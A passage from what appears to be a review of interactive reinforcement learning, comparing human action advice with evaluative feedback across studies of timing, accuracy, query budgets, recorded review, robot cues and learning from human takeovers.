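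### Late answers and too much praise

Bignold and colleagues suggest that the feedback was inaccurate because it came late. A student who thinks too long about one move presses the key after the agent has made the next one. The feedback is then applied to that next move, which, if the agent is untrained, has little to do with the move the student was judging. Late advice is usually still correct, because the car should keep accelerating in the same direction until it stops. If the car turns round every 20 steps, advice that is always one step late is wrong only once in 20.

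The errors fit this explanation. Mistaken advice was most common in the states where the best direction changes, while mistaken feedback had no obvious pattern. But lateness alone would not have pushed accuracy below 50%. If a student judged every move perfectly but always one step late, and the agent picked at random among its three actions, the label would still be correct whenever the current and previous moves were both right (one time in nine) or both wrong (four times in nine). Accuracy would then be about 56%.

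Excessive praise can explain the rest. On average, 66% of the students' labels were positive, and at least one student gave only praise. If a random agent gets one move in three right and the labels are unrelated to the moves, labels with this much praise would be correct about 45% of the time. The students' 48.5% lies between the two figures.

An agent that does well deserves more praise than criticism, so Bignold and colleagues are too strict in treating any share of praise above 50% as a sign of bias. But the students' accuracy was too low for them to have been simply praising good moves. For an agent that moves at random, the two averages together imply that students approved of 72% of correct moves and 63% of wrong ones. Approval would then raise the probability that a move was correct from 33% to only 36%. The labels carry almost no information, even without assuming that errors are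 equally likely in both directions. A few students may still have judged carefully, since accuracy varied much more among those who gave feedback than among those who gave advice.

Approval can also weaken the effect of the task's own reward. The car loses one point at every step until it reaches the top, and each approval adds one point, so an agent that gets approval at every step loses nothing by staying in the valley.

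Bignold and colleagues could check the effect of late answers in their data by matching each label to the previous move and recalculating accuracy. They recorded response times but don't report them. An algorithm that allows for slow responses, as Deep TAMER does, might have learned something from the same key presses. The 48.5% figure therefore reflects both the students and an interface that applied every answer to the latest move.

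Researchers and teachers may also disagree about what deserves approval. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) examined how people explain their decisions to correct a robot without instructions on how or when to do so. Some judge the robot against its earlier attempts, as the trainers of MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual dog did. Bignold and colleagues counted a label as accurate only if it agreed with the optimal action, so they would have counted praise for an improved but still wrong move as a mistake. People also distinguish between a single slip and a persistent pattern, so the timing of their interventions is not random, unlike that of most simulated teachers.

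### Less frustration with an agent that obeys

The 24 people in Krening's study included a piano teacher, a lawyer and a Marine veteran, and none was an expert in machine learning. Each person trained two agents in Radiation World by speaking to them. One agent took advice, using Newtonian Action Advice, and the other took critique, using policy shaping. Half the participants began with each agent, and they could stop whenever they liked.

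People reported less frustration (p = 0.005) and trained for less time (p = 0.0008) when they gave advice, and their agents earned more reward. They also rated the advised agent as more intelligent and found it easier to see how the agent used their input.

The number of inputs did not differ significantly (p = 0.26). Krening concludes that the two agents required equal effort, but a test that finds no difference among 24 people does not prove that there is none. The count also does not measure how hard each input was to give. If the counts were about equal, the shorter training time suggests that people gave more inputs per minute when advising.

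The advised agent obeyed every instruction at once, while the critiqued agent changed its behaviour gradually. According to Krening, people's frustration depended mainly on whether they felt powerless, whether they understood the agent's choices, how complex the instructions were and whether the agent responded immediately. Most of these depend on the algorithm as well as on the type of message. Critique was also harder for the software to interpret. People giving advice used only four words, whereas people giving critique could say anything, such as "You're wasting time". A program trained on film reviews then classified each remark as positive or negative, and any misclassification would have reached the agent as if the person had made the mistake.

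How an agent responds can change how much help people give, even when the channel stays the same. In the maze without hazards, Srivastava and colleagues found that people gave less advice to the agents they met later in the session, perhaps because they were tired or had lost interest. The exception was the agent that followed advice only 60% of the time, whose unreliability kept people involved but also frustrated them. A high answer rate can therefore be a sign that an agent is ignoring some of the advice it gets.

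### Suggesting and judging with a real robot

Koert and colleagues had 20 people teach a real robot two tasks, using two interfaces for each. In the kitchen task, which came from their simulations, people knew which ingredients the cocktail needed. In the sorting task, the robot had to sort objects into two boxes by a rule that people had not been told.

With both interfaces, the robot displayed its planned action and the person could reject it. The suggesting interface also let the person choose a different action, while the judging interface let them rate the action after the robot had carried it out. The table gives the number of episodes the robot took to earn 80% of the maximum reward in the kitchen task and the full reward in the sorting task.

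| | Kitchen, suggesting | Kitchen, judging | Sorting, suggesting | Sorting, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median episodes needed | 5 | 5.5 | 12 | 11 |
| Median teaching time in minutes | 17 | 28 | 13 | 22 |
| People who would choose this interface in future | 11 | 2 | 16 | 1 |

Without human help, the robot needed a median of 111 episodes for the kitchen task and 16.5 for the sorting task. Both interfaces made learning significantly faster, and the small differences between them were not significant (p = 0.19 and p = 0.67).

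All 20 people took longer to teach with the judging interface than with the suggesting interface, in both tasks. This was partly because the suggesting interface waited up to 10 seconds for an answer, while the judging interface waited up to 5 seconds for a rejection and then up to 10 more for a rating.

People's behaviour also added to the time. Most used the judging interface to give advice, rejecting plans until the robot proposed the action they wanted and then praising it. If all seven actions in the kitchen task are available and the robot proposes them in random order, this takes three rejections on average. Because people used feedback this way, the experiment does not show how well feedback works alone. The two interfaces may have produced similar learning because people used both to tell the robot which action to take.

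Feedback confused some people. One person repeatedly gave the correct action a negative rating because the robot had first proposed a wrong one, and the robot learned poorly. Others rated how well the robot had gripped an object instead of whether gripping it was the right choice. Koert and colleagues found that most people immediately understood what a suggestion meant.

In the kitchen task, 18 of the 20 people said that they communicated best with the suggesting interface, and 12 felt most certain that their input was useful when they used it. Some became bored and distracted when they could only reject and rate. But one person found that judging took less active thinking, and another complained that a robot following suggestions was only copying. Six people wanted to combine the two interfaces. Koert and colleagues caution that a sample of 20 can show only tendencies.

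### When a person can judge but not advise

People knew how to solve the problem in both the car trial and the kitchen task, which gave advice an important advantage. In other tasks, people may be able to judge an action without knowing a better one. Koert and colleagues expect that people could still reject a disastrous plan, or judge an action whose effects they had not foreseen.

Feedback had no clear advantage in the sorting task, although the task seems to suit it because people did not know the rule. At the end of each episode, both the person and the robot learned whether the object was in the right box, so the person's judgement of the result gave the robot no new information. Feedback is more useful when the person notices something that the task's reward leaves out.

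*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) used virtual reality to study how safe people feel when a robot moves around them. People know whether they feel safe, but may not know which path the robot should take. One group gave feedback whenever they wanted to, and another gave it when the system asked. Volunteered feedback matched people's sense of safety, as measured by a questionnaire afterwards, better than requested feedback did.

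An experimenter who raises availability by asking more questions may therefore get less accurate answers. But Metz and colleagues note that answering a question is quicker and easier than watching for the right moment to volunteer feedback. A person with little time may be able to answer a few questions but not to watch continuously.

Researchers rarely measure whether people's feedback is correct or when it arrives. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 studies from 2020 to 2025 in which people gave feedback to robots, and found two that evaluated whether the feedback was correct and one that evaluated its timing.

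### What an answer costs

Metz and colleagues suggest measuring the effort of giving feedback by timing people and by asking them how demanding they found it. The studies of advice and feedback report few measurements of either kind. Koert and colleagues recorded total times, but these include the robot's movements and the timers, so they do not show how long a person needs for one answer. Senft and colleagues report that correcting a robot's planned actions did not give the teacher a high workload, but people in that study could also approve an action by doing nothing.

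Bignold and colleagues argue that evaluating generally takes less effort than advising, because the person only has to decide whether an action was right, while the effort of advising grows with the size of the task and the number of actions. But they suggest the opposite when they discuss the car. A student can advise by following a simple rule, such as accelerating in the direction of travel, without paying attention to what the agent chose. To give feedback, the student also has to notice the agent's choice and compare it with the rule.

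The earlier count of labels shows how slow advice can be and still save time. When every answer is correct and there are four actions, advice saves time if it takes less than 2.25 times as long as a judgement. The limit rises to 4.4 times with eight actions, while with two actions advice has to be at least as quick as a judgement. Human errors change these limits, and feedback as inaccurate as the students' carries too little information for any realistic speed to make up for it.

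This calculation counts only the time people spend answering. The students who gave feedback answered on about a quarter of the steps but had to watch all of them. When watching takes most of a person's time, answering quickly saves little time, and how soon the agent can work without supervision matters more.

### What wrong answers do

Mistaken advice takes effect immediately because it decides the agent's next move. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (Cruz, Magg and colleagues, 2019) tested how much this matters with a simulated robot that had to wipe a table. The task has 53 states and seven actions, and many wrong actions, such as putting the sponge down in the wrong place, end the attempt with a loss of one point. Each of the teacher's messages named an action, although the paper calls them feedback.

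The accuracy of the advice mattered much more than how often the teacher gave it. When the teacher advised on 25% of steps, advice that was 95% accurate worked almost as well as perfect advice, but with 80% accuracy the robot did about as well as it would have without advice. At 75% accuracy, giving more advice slightly reduced the reward.

An agent that has already learned a task but always obeys advice would do better if an unreliable adviser spoke less often. Suppose the task has ten steps and any wrong action makes the attempt fail. With advice on a quarter of the steps, the agent fails in 12% of attempts if the advice is 95% accurate and in 40% if it is 80% accurate. With 80% accurate advice on every step, it fails in 89%.

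A robot can limit the harm from bad advice by ignoring some of the advice it receives. In the table-wiping task, robots that followed only a quarter of the advice did much better than fully obedient ones when accuracy was low. They also did far better than unaided robots when the advice was perfect, even though they followed it on only about 6% of steps (a quarter of 25%). This is further evidence that very rare advice can be valuable, but Cruz and colleagues did not test evaluative feedback.

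They also found that the best performer is not necessarily the best teacher. Their teachers were agents that had learned the task alone. One had specialised in the shorter of two routes and earned an average of 0.11 points per episode. Another had explored both routes about equally and earned slightly less than zero. Robots learned faster and earned more with the second teacher, because the specialist had learned little about what to do in states away from its usual route. A learner's mistakes take it to such states, so a human expert who has only ever done the task correctly could have the same weakness.

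Another protection is to rely on advice only until the agent has learned enough to do better without it, as Frazier and Riedl's agents did when half of their advice was random. Koert and colleagues gave their robot a similar rule and designed the sorting task to test it. The robot had to sort orange and blue objects by weight, which it could measure by lifting them but people could not see. People could easily assume that the robot should sort by colour, but they could still give useful advice about the rest of the task, such as going to the object and picking it up before moving to a box.

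A number called self-confidence, β, set the balance between the robot's table of scores from the person's input and its own Q-values:

1. At first β was 0, so the robot followed the person's input wherever it had any.
2. After seven episodes, β rose by 0.2 per episode until it reached 1. The robot relied on its own Q-values with probability β.
3. If the person suggested an action that disagreed with the Q-values, the robot objected with probability β and proposed an alternative. The person could accept the alternative or insist on their own choice.

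In simulation, random advice about which box to use harmed learning. With the self-confidence rule, the robot stopped relying on that advice but kept the useful advice about the order of actions, so it learned slightly faster than it did without help. However, the simulated person accepted every objection.

Real people were less willing to accept the robot's objections. Only eight of the 20 accepted all of them, and six rejected more than 60%, including one who rejected them all. One person wrote "Me and the robot are a real team now", while another felt that the robot wanted to force its opinion on them. Several wanted to know the reasons for its proposals. Even so, every robot learned a perfect policy within 20 episodes, according to tests the researchers ran without the person's involvement.

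Some people noticed that they did not know the rule. Between their first and second rounds of teaching, the median number of inputs about which box to use fell from 29 to 21, and the median number of "I don't know" answers rose from 5 to 11.5. Neither change was statistically significant (p = 0.052 and p = 0.14). If people give less advice when they are unsure, lower availability can come with higher accuracy, whereas simulations usually treat the two as independent.

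Feedback has an advantage over advice when the person is persistently wrong. Even after the robot has learned the task, a person who keeps advising it to use the wrong box can still make it do so. Mistaken ratings no longer matter at that stage, because the robot has stopped consulting the table that stores them.

Under the self-confidence rule, β depends only on the number of episodes, and the researchers chose the schedule to match how quickly the robot could learn this small task alone. In a task where rewards are rarer, the same schedule would make the robot dismiss good advice before it had learned anything better. The person must also make another decision each time the robot objects, so correcting their mistakes takes more of their time.

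## Choosing when to use the person's time

Most of the simulated teachers described so far answered at random moments. A person with little time can instead save answers for important moments, or let the agent ask when it needs help. This choice can determine whether a few answers help at all, so it affects any comparison between action advice and evaluative feedback.

### Spending a budget of advice

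Torrey and Taylor tested four rules for when a trained agent should advise a new learner, given a budget of B pieces of advice. The simplest rule, early advising, uses the whole budget in the first B states the learner meets, when it knows least.

Importance advising saves the budget for states where the choice of action matters. The teacher measures importance as the gap between its own highest and lowest Q-values in the state:

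I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose Pac-Man is at a junction with a ghost below. The teacher values up, left and right at 1,200 points each and down at 700, so I(s) = 500. In an empty corridor, where the two possible moves are worth 1,200 and 1,190, I(s) = 10. A teacher with a threshold of 200 gives advice at the junction but not in the corridor.

With mistake correcting, the learner also announces its planned move, and the teacher gives an answer only if the state is important and the planned move is wrong. If a learner already chooses well in 70% of important states, importance advising wastes 70% of its answers, and mistake correcting makes the budget last about 3.3 times as long. If the learner cannot announce its plans, the teacher can use predictive advising, which guesses the next move with a model trained on the learner's past moves.

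In Pac-Man, the budget was 1,000 answers, about half the number of steps in one well-played game, and the learners trained for 1,000 games. Torrey and Taylor gave some learners a simple description of the game and others a more carefully designed one that allowed higher scores. With the simple description, all four rules helped, and mistake correcting and predictive advising helped most. With the better description, every rule except early advising gave a significant benefit. The best teachers spread their advice over 20 games with importance advising, 60 with predictive advising and 100 with mistake correcting.

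The differences were smaller on the underpowered car task, with a budget of 100 answers. States in that task vary less in importance, and the teacher correctly predicted only about half of the learner's moves, compared with around 80% in most of the Pac-Man tests.

Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the best, but a person teaching a new task could not run this search. They also used only one budget per task, so their results do not show how the benefit of advice shrinks as the budget B falls.

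The importance formula is only a rough guide to where advice is valuable. At the junction with the ghost, a learner that moves at random loses 125 points on average, because only one move in four is bad. If one move were worth 1,200 and the other three 900, it would lose 225 on average, but I(s) would be lower, at 300. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* adds that the teacher's Q-values are correct only if the learner keeps following the teacher's policy. A learner that follows the advice once and then returns to its own policy may never collect the reward that gave the advised move its high Q-value.

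### Who has to watch

Giving fewer answers does not necessarily take less of a person's attention. Under mistake correcting, a human teacher would have to check every planned move, including the many that need no answer. Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022) note in *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that in practice the person may also have to notice a mistake, reverse it and suggest something better.

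If the agent decides when to ask, the person can do other things between requests. In *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2019), agents ask for advice in unfamiliar states, which they detect with two neural networks. The first network has fixed random weights, and the agent trains the second to match the first's output in the states the agent visits. The match is poor in states the agent has rarely seen, so a large error is a signal to ask. Each agent has one budget for asking for advice and another for giving it.

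Other methods refine the decision to ask. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures uncertainty only for the action the car is about to take. In *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent can consult a model of the teacher, built from earlier advice, instead of asking again. *Learning to Trust* (2025) penalizes each request and includes the number of remaining requests in the agent's state, so that the agent can plan how to use them.

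The agent and the teacher can also share the decision. Amir and colleagues (2016) proposed a strategy in which the learner asks for advice when a state seems important, and the teacher then decides whether to answer. *Let's Do the Time Warp Again* (Burn, Crabbe and Hwa, 2021) reports that this strategy worked about as well as Torrey and Taylor's rules and took much less of the teacher's attention.

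### Asking when progress stalls

*Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* introduces SPARQ, which tracks the agent's progress instead of its uncertainty. Progress can mean recent returns or distance from the goal. The agent asks for help if progress falls by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps. It must also have budget left and have waited long enough since its last question. The teacher's action then replaces the agent's own, so the answer works as action advice, although it also changes the reward.

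The researchers tested SPARQ on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube, with a simulated teacher. Without help, the arm succeeded in 61% of attempts. With SPARQ, it succeeded every time and used 13.2% of the budget, about half the 26.6% used by asking at every step. But asking at random moments also succeeded every time, and used 12.6%.

The researchers explain that the task was so simple that many moments were equally good for asking. The arm that asked at every step needed only 1.33 questions per success, which suggests that an attempt took little more than one step and left hardly any moments to choose between. SPARQ did spread its questions more evenly over training, which might suit a person better, but the researchers did not test this with people.

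### Asking when the answer is worth its price

An unfamiliar state may not require help if every plausible estimate favours the same action. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, therefore let the agent estimate what an answer would be worth before asking for it:

1. The agent predicts which answers the adviser might give, and how likely each one is.
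2. It works out what it would do after each answer, and how much better that would be than acting without advice.
3. It averages these gains and subtracts a margin for error.
4. It asks if the result is at least as large as the price of a question.

For example, the agent is about to explore by going right, which it values at 0.50, but it values going left at 0.60. It expects the adviser to say "left" with probability 0.6, and any other answer would not change its action. The expected gain from asking is therefore 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06. If this gain must exceed the penalty for asking by at least 0.02, the agent asks when the penalty is no more than 0.04.

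The main experiments used a small language model, Qwen2.5, as the adviser, in versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The agent had to reach an object in a grid world called BabyAI. The table gives the results with the smaller adviser, averaged over 20 runs of 60 episodes.

| When the agent asks | Average return | Questions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.093 | 0 |
| At every step, within the budget | 0.056 | 3,408 |
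| When it is uncertain | 0.087 | 557 |
| When the expected gain exceeds the price | 0.122 | 75 |

On this task, constant advice was worse than none because the adviser often recommended poor actions, which replaced the choices of an improving agent. It is therefore not meaningful to calculate what share of constant advice's benefit remains when advice is rare.

Shihab and colleagues then tested whether the new rule improved the timing of questions or only reduced their number. They compared it with agents that asked the same number of questions at random times or as early as possible. The rule beat random timing in only one of four combinations of task and adviser, and it never did significantly better than asking early. On a second task, asking by expected gain did not improve on never asking, even though the agent asked about 60 questions per run. The rule worked better in a small artificial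 task where the researchers could calculate the true value of each question. There it achieved 47% of the possible improvement with 0.12 questions per episode, while an agent that always asked used 7.8.

These experiments show that a few answers can help even when thousands would do harm, and that a more complicated rule for when to ask should be used only if it works better than asking early. They are weaker evidence about people. In the trial with the underpowered car, people's advice was 95% accurate, so constant advice from a person might not have been harmful. A language model doesn't get tired or volunteer help, and it tends to repeat the same mistake when asked the same question. A person also needs time to understand the situation after an interruption, so answering two questions together may take less effort than answering them an hour apart.

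The rule also uses the agent's current estimates to calculate the value of each possible answer, so it leaves out the benefit of advice that would show those estimates are wrong. Finding such errors is often the main reason to ask a person.

### Choosing which behaviour to judge

How well evaluative feedback works also depends on which states the person evaluates. Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Which Rewards Matter?*, using recorded behaviour with no reward labels. A selection rule chose which states to label with the task's true reward. The agent then learned from the recordings, treating every other reward as zero.

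They compared three main rules. The first favours states that the agent visits often. The second, a guided rule, begins the same way but gradually moves towards states that lead to the most promising state found so far. The third picks states uniformly at random. The table shows average returns on two small tasks: CliffWalk, where the agent must avoid falling off a cliff, and TwoRooms, where it must pass from one room to another. The results for the first two rules are from the versions that follow the agent's latest policy.

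| Task and share of states labelled | Often visited | Guided | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliffWalk, 10% | −392 | −617 | −1,157 |
| CliffWalk, 50% | −87 | −89 | −1,236 |
| CliffWalk, 90% | −97 | −39 | −426 |
| TwoRooms, 10% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| TwoRooms, 50% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| TwoRooms, 90% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

In CliffWalk, choosing often-visited states worked best with a small budget, and the guided rule worked best with a large one, once the agent's estimates became more reliable. In TwoRooms, uniform choice worked best at every budget. The recordings rarely included the passage between the rooms, so rules based on visits tended to miss it.

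With half of the states labelled in TwoRooms, the agent earned 70% of the maximum return under one rule and 20% under the others. An experimenter who tested only one rule could conclude that feedback works well or badly when human time is scarce, depending on the rule.

Chaudhari and colleagues also searched for the best possible sets of labels. These sets covered states on good routes, states near those routes from which the agent could recover, and dangerous states, which were worth labelling even with a small budget. Importance advising also favours dangerous states. However, the labels in their study were true rewards, not human judgements of actions, and an agent cannot tell from a reward of zero whether a step was good.

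A teacher may also need to judge more or less often as training progresses. Harnack and colleagues trained simulated robot arms to reach a target. On a random share of moves, a program checked whether the hand had moved further from the target. If so, the agent undid the move and tried another. With a seven-joint arm, they compared failure rates when the fastest learners were failing 25% of the time. Compared with no help, judging 30% of moves lowered the failure rate by 17 percentage points, while judging 99% raised it by 61 points.

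Constant correction may make training too easy, so that the agent rarely meets the situations it must later handle alone. With a two-joint version of the arm, the agent did better when it received no judgements at first, then judgements on half of its moves, and finally on nearly all of them. Scarce feedback early in training can therefore be better than constant feedback.

### Giving both channels the same freedom

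A comparison between action advice and evaluative feedback is unfair if only one of them can be reserved for chosen moments. Imagine a task with 100 equally common states and four actions in each, where the choice of action matters in only ten states. If every answer is correct and the agent remembers it, the average number of answers needed to learn the best action in those ten states is as follows:

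| When the person answers | Advice | Right-or-wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the ten states that matter | 10 | 22.5 |
| At random | 100 or more | 225 or more |

An experiment that compared well-timed advice with randomly timed labels would show a difference of at least 22.5 times, but only a factor of 2.25 would come from the type of answer. The rest would come from timing. Comparing Torrey and Taylor's results with those of Griffith and colleagues would confuse the effect of timing with that of answer type, because Torrey and Taylor's teachers chose when to advise, whereas Griffith and colleagues' simulated teacher gave labels at random.

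Using the same rule for both channels would not be fair either. Correct advice is most informative when the agent has no idea which action is best, but a label is most informative when the agent's favourite action is as likely to be right as wrong. Asking for input when the agent is most uncertain therefore favours advice. A fair test, which none of these experiments provides, would give both channels the same budget, find a good rule for each, and count the time people spend watching as well as answering.

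### When scarcity favours feedback

Live advice requires someone to be present while the agent acts. Suppose an agent runs for eight hours and gets into serious difficulty five times, at unpredictable moments. A person who watches for ten minutes has only about a 10% chance of seeing any of them. With a recording and a way to find the difficult moments, the person could spend all ten minutes judging what the agent did in them.

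*Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice* (Judah, Roy and colleagues, 2010) describes a system that let people review an agent's play from a recording. The agent controlled five soldiers against five enemies in a strategy game that moved too fast for live comments. Users watched a recorded battle, paused it, scrolled back and forth, and marked any available action as good or bad. The agent then practised alone, using both the marks and the game's reward.

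The researchers tested the value of the marks by giving the agent only some of them. They used marks from four of their ten users, the best and worst teachers on each of two maps. The shares below come from the agent's scores after 100 practice battles, compared with those of an agent that practised without marks.

| Total marks given by the user | Benefit kept with a quarter of the marks | With half | With three quarters |
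|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 18% | 74% | 89% |
| 115 | 18% | 41% | 91% |
| 36 | 23% | 27% | 74% |
| 91 | −32% | 57% | 84% |

Practicing for 500 battles without marks helped the agent less than any user's marks did, including those of the user who gave only 33. But with only a quarter of any user's marks, the agent kept less than a quarter of the benefit, and in one case it did worse than an agent without help. Each score is an average of only five runs, and there was no comparison with advice.

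The marks also mixed evaluative feedback with action advice, because users could mark an action as good even if the agent had not taken it. Judah and colleagues expected that users would often mark the agent's choice as bad and one alternative as good. Their results are therefore clearer evidence for reviewing recorded behaviour than for choosing judgements over advice.

The main study also showed a drawback of making people wait. Users taught one system that learned only from their marks, and another that practised for three to seven minutes between sessions. Most gave the first system nearly twice as many marks as the second. Nine of the ten users reached a score of 50 with the first system, and six did with the second. Outside a study, people would not have to sit through the practice.

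### Naming better actions afterwards

People can also give advice about recorded behaviour. In *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2022) first taught an agent to follow simple instructions, such as "head for this point", then used those instructions to teach new tasks in two ways. In the live version, a coach guided the agent as it acted, and a second policy learned to copy the successful behaviour without the coach.

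In the delayed version, the agent acted alone, and the coach later gave instructions at several points in the recording. The instruction-following policy then produced a good action for every recorded step, and the agent learned to imitate those actions, so a single instruction could correct many moves.

In two maze tasks, one with a moving point and one with a four-legged robot, delayed advice worked as well as live advice or better, but in BabyAI it worked worse. It may have worked well in the mazes because the agent got corrections in places it had reached through its own mistakes, while a live coach would have kept it away from those places. The coaches were programs, and their instructions named places to head for rather than single moves. Each result is an average of three runs. The method also requires new recordings and instructions several times during training, so one evening's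 review would not be enough.

The person can also rewind the task. Burn and colleagues had 49 college students teach an agent to play Frogger. The students could stop the game, rewind up to 50 steps, and control the frog from there. Each had ten minutes and a limit of 5,000 actions. The agents then continued learning alone.

| Help during training | Average final reward |
|---|---|
| None | 26.4 |
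| A person who can rewind the game | 41.0 |
| A program using mistake correcting | 42.5 |
| A program using importance advising | 44.8 |

Ten minutes of human help gave 79% of the improvement that the best program achieved, even though the programs had to follow the agent throughout its training. The agents that played better immediately after their lessons ended up slightly worse than the others (39.3 against 42.2), perhaps because they had explored less. Testing an agent right after a lesson may therefore be a misleading way to measure how useful the lesson was.

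Rewinding lets a slow person give advice before the action, but the person must still be there, and the computer must be able to restore the task to an earlier state, which is impossible when, for example, a real robot has dropped a glass.

### What late advice loses

Advice that arrives after the action cannot prevent damage. It also cannot lead the agent to new situations, because the person can correct only what was recorded. In the ten-step chain with four actions per step, where a wrong move ends the attempt, an agent that moves at random has a 79% chance of reaching the fourth step at least once in 100 attempts, but only a 2.4% chance of reaching the seventh. A person who reviews all 100 recordings will probably never see the seventh step, and so cannot say what to do there.

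After such a review, the agent can practise again from further along the chain, so several short reviews spread over training are more useful than one long review at the start. Late feedback has the same limit, because a person cannot judge moves the agent never made. Delayed advice loses the advantage of its timing but keeps that of its content.

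## Whether the result carries over to robots and language models

Most direct comparisons of action advice and evaluative feedback use tasks with fewer than ten actions. A robot that can walk in any direction and a language model writing a paragraph both have far more actions to choose from. With more actions, correct advice is more informative but also harder to give.

### Telling a robot "more to the left"

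The relative feedback used in *CueLearner*, such as "more to the left", is a compromise between action advice and evaluative feedback. The researchers tested these cues on two simulated tasks. In a billiards game, the agent chose which direction to strike the cue ball and earned a point for each ball it pocketed. In a navigation task, a four-legged robot had to walk to a goal 5 to 15 metres away and got no reward until it arrived or hit something.

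The researchers first collected human cues about random actions and trained a model to predict them. During reinforcement learning, the model corrected the agent's plans in every second episode, with no further need for a person. For example, if the robot is about to walk 60 degrees to the right of the best direction, the model predicts "left", shifts the plan by about 20 degrees, and repeats this until it predicts almost no further change.

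They compared this method with two others. One trained a model on the correct direction in each state. The paper calls these answers demonstrations, but they amount to stored action advice. The other trained a model on right-or-wrong labels. The table gives the number of answers each method needed for a similar improvement.

| Task | Correct directions | Relative cues | Right-or-wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
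| Billiards | About as many as cues | 500 to 1,000 | Five times as many as cues |
| Navigation | 50 to 100 | 350 to 500 | Almost ten times as many as cues |

In the navigation task, 100 answers would therefore have been enough for advice but far too few for right-or-wrong labels. This is some of the best evidence that advice makes better use of scarce human time when there are many possible actions. However, simply walking towards the goal worked about as well as the advice, so the agent may have needed few answers only because the task has such a simple solution. In billiards, which has no equally simple rule, naming the exact direction was no better than giving a hint.

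The information in each answer explains the billiards result well. The simulated teacher labelled a shot right if it was within 5 degrees of the correct direction, so a label on a random shot carries 0.18 bits. A cue carries about one bit, or 5.5 times as much. In the navigation task, the tolerance was 20 degrees and a label carries 0.50 bits, so information alone would predict a twofold difference, but the observed difference was tenfold. The rest may come from how well each model generalised from its answers.

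In a final test, the researchers gave 500 cues themselves in under 40 minutes, or less than five seconds per cue, and the resulting policy worked on a real robot. If people needed to give as many answers as the simulated teachers did, right-or-wrong labels in the navigation task would take less time than cues only if each label took less than half a second. Choosing the correct direction would take less time than cues even at 15 seconds per choice. The researchers did not time people giving labels or directions.

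Cues also work only where actions have an order. A person can tell a robot to turn further left, but "grasp" and "pour" have no such direction between them. The learned corrections also didn't help when the robot needed to change its behaviour substantially. In a building unlike those it had trained in, the robot reached its goal in 68% of attempts without corrections and 61% with them. When a planning program replaced the learned model as the source of corrections, success rose to 93%, so the failure came from the model's limited ability to generalise, not from the use of cues.

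### Two ways to learn from a takeover

When a robot seems about to fail, a supervisor can take the controls for a few seconds. This gives the robot both advice and feedback, because the person's movements show what to do and the decision to step in indicates that the robot was doing badly. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) combines the two by training a robot to copy the person's actions and avoid its own actions that the person interrupted.

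Comparing a learner that only copies the person with one that only avoids takeovers could show which message is more useful for the same human effort. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) made a comparison of this kind. Its learner gives the robot's last action before a takeover a reward of −1 and every other action a reward of 0, then uses reinforcement learning to make takeovers rarer. It also trains on what happened while the person was in control, but does not try to copy the person. HG-DAgger, an existing method, instead imitates the person's actions and ignores what the takeover implies about the robot's own actions.

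Both methods learned from simulated people of varying skill on tasks such as turning a pen in a robotic hand and making a two-legged robot walk. A score of 100 in the table equals the performance of a reference expert.

| Task and score of the simulated person | Penalty, well-timed takeovers | Penalty, random takeovers | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen, 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
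| Walking, 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walking, 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping, 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopping, 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

When the simulated person was unskilled, copying gave poor results, while the penalty often produced a robot that performed far better than the person. But these simulated people could judge actions much better than they could act. They had about a 95% chance of taking over when a separate set of Q-values rated their own action sufficiently higher than the robot's. With less accurate Q-values, the robots learned less. The results therefore favour feedback when people can recognise a mistake but cannot correct it well.

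Luo and colleagues also proved limits on how far each method's final policy can fall short of the best one. The limit for copying depends on how well the person acts, while the limit for the penalty depends on how well the person acts or judges, whichever is better.

Random takeovers contain no judgement of the robot, yet the hopping robot still scored at least 75 with them. Some of its success must have come from something else, perhaps the recorded examples used at the start of training. The comparison was also uneven, because the simulated person used a different rule for taking over when the robot learned by copying. That rule had a large effect on the score. On the walking task, copying a skilled person who took over on a random 85% of steps gave a score of 113 instead of 54.

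In a separate test, a real person supervised a robot arm, which learned to fit a peg into a tight hole in 20 minutes using the penalty. Luo and colleagues did not test copying on the same task.

### When real people take over

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with real people. Four people supervised simulated robot arms on two tasks, using six learning methods. The robots learned something by copying with HG-DAgger, but with the penalty method they learned neither task within the limit of 8,000 or 12,000 steps.

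Their study of eight other training supervisors, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, suggests why a penalty on the last action may work poorly. People usually took over after progress had stalled for a while, and the robot's last action before a takeover was hardly worse than its actions at other times. A simulated supervisor that took over after single poor actions predicted real takeovers badly. Only 11% of its takeovers matched one by a real person, compared with 8% for random timing and 17.5% for a rule based on recent progress.

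The people's actions were also far from perfect. After an action during a takeover, the shortest way to finish the task took on average 3.16 times as many steps as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations that people recorded separately. Depending on the person, 52% to 70% of corrective actions were better than what the robot would have done. Nearly a third of takeovers left the robot further from its goal. These figures partly reflect the difficulty of the controls, since steering a robot arm with a hand controller is harder than saying "go right".

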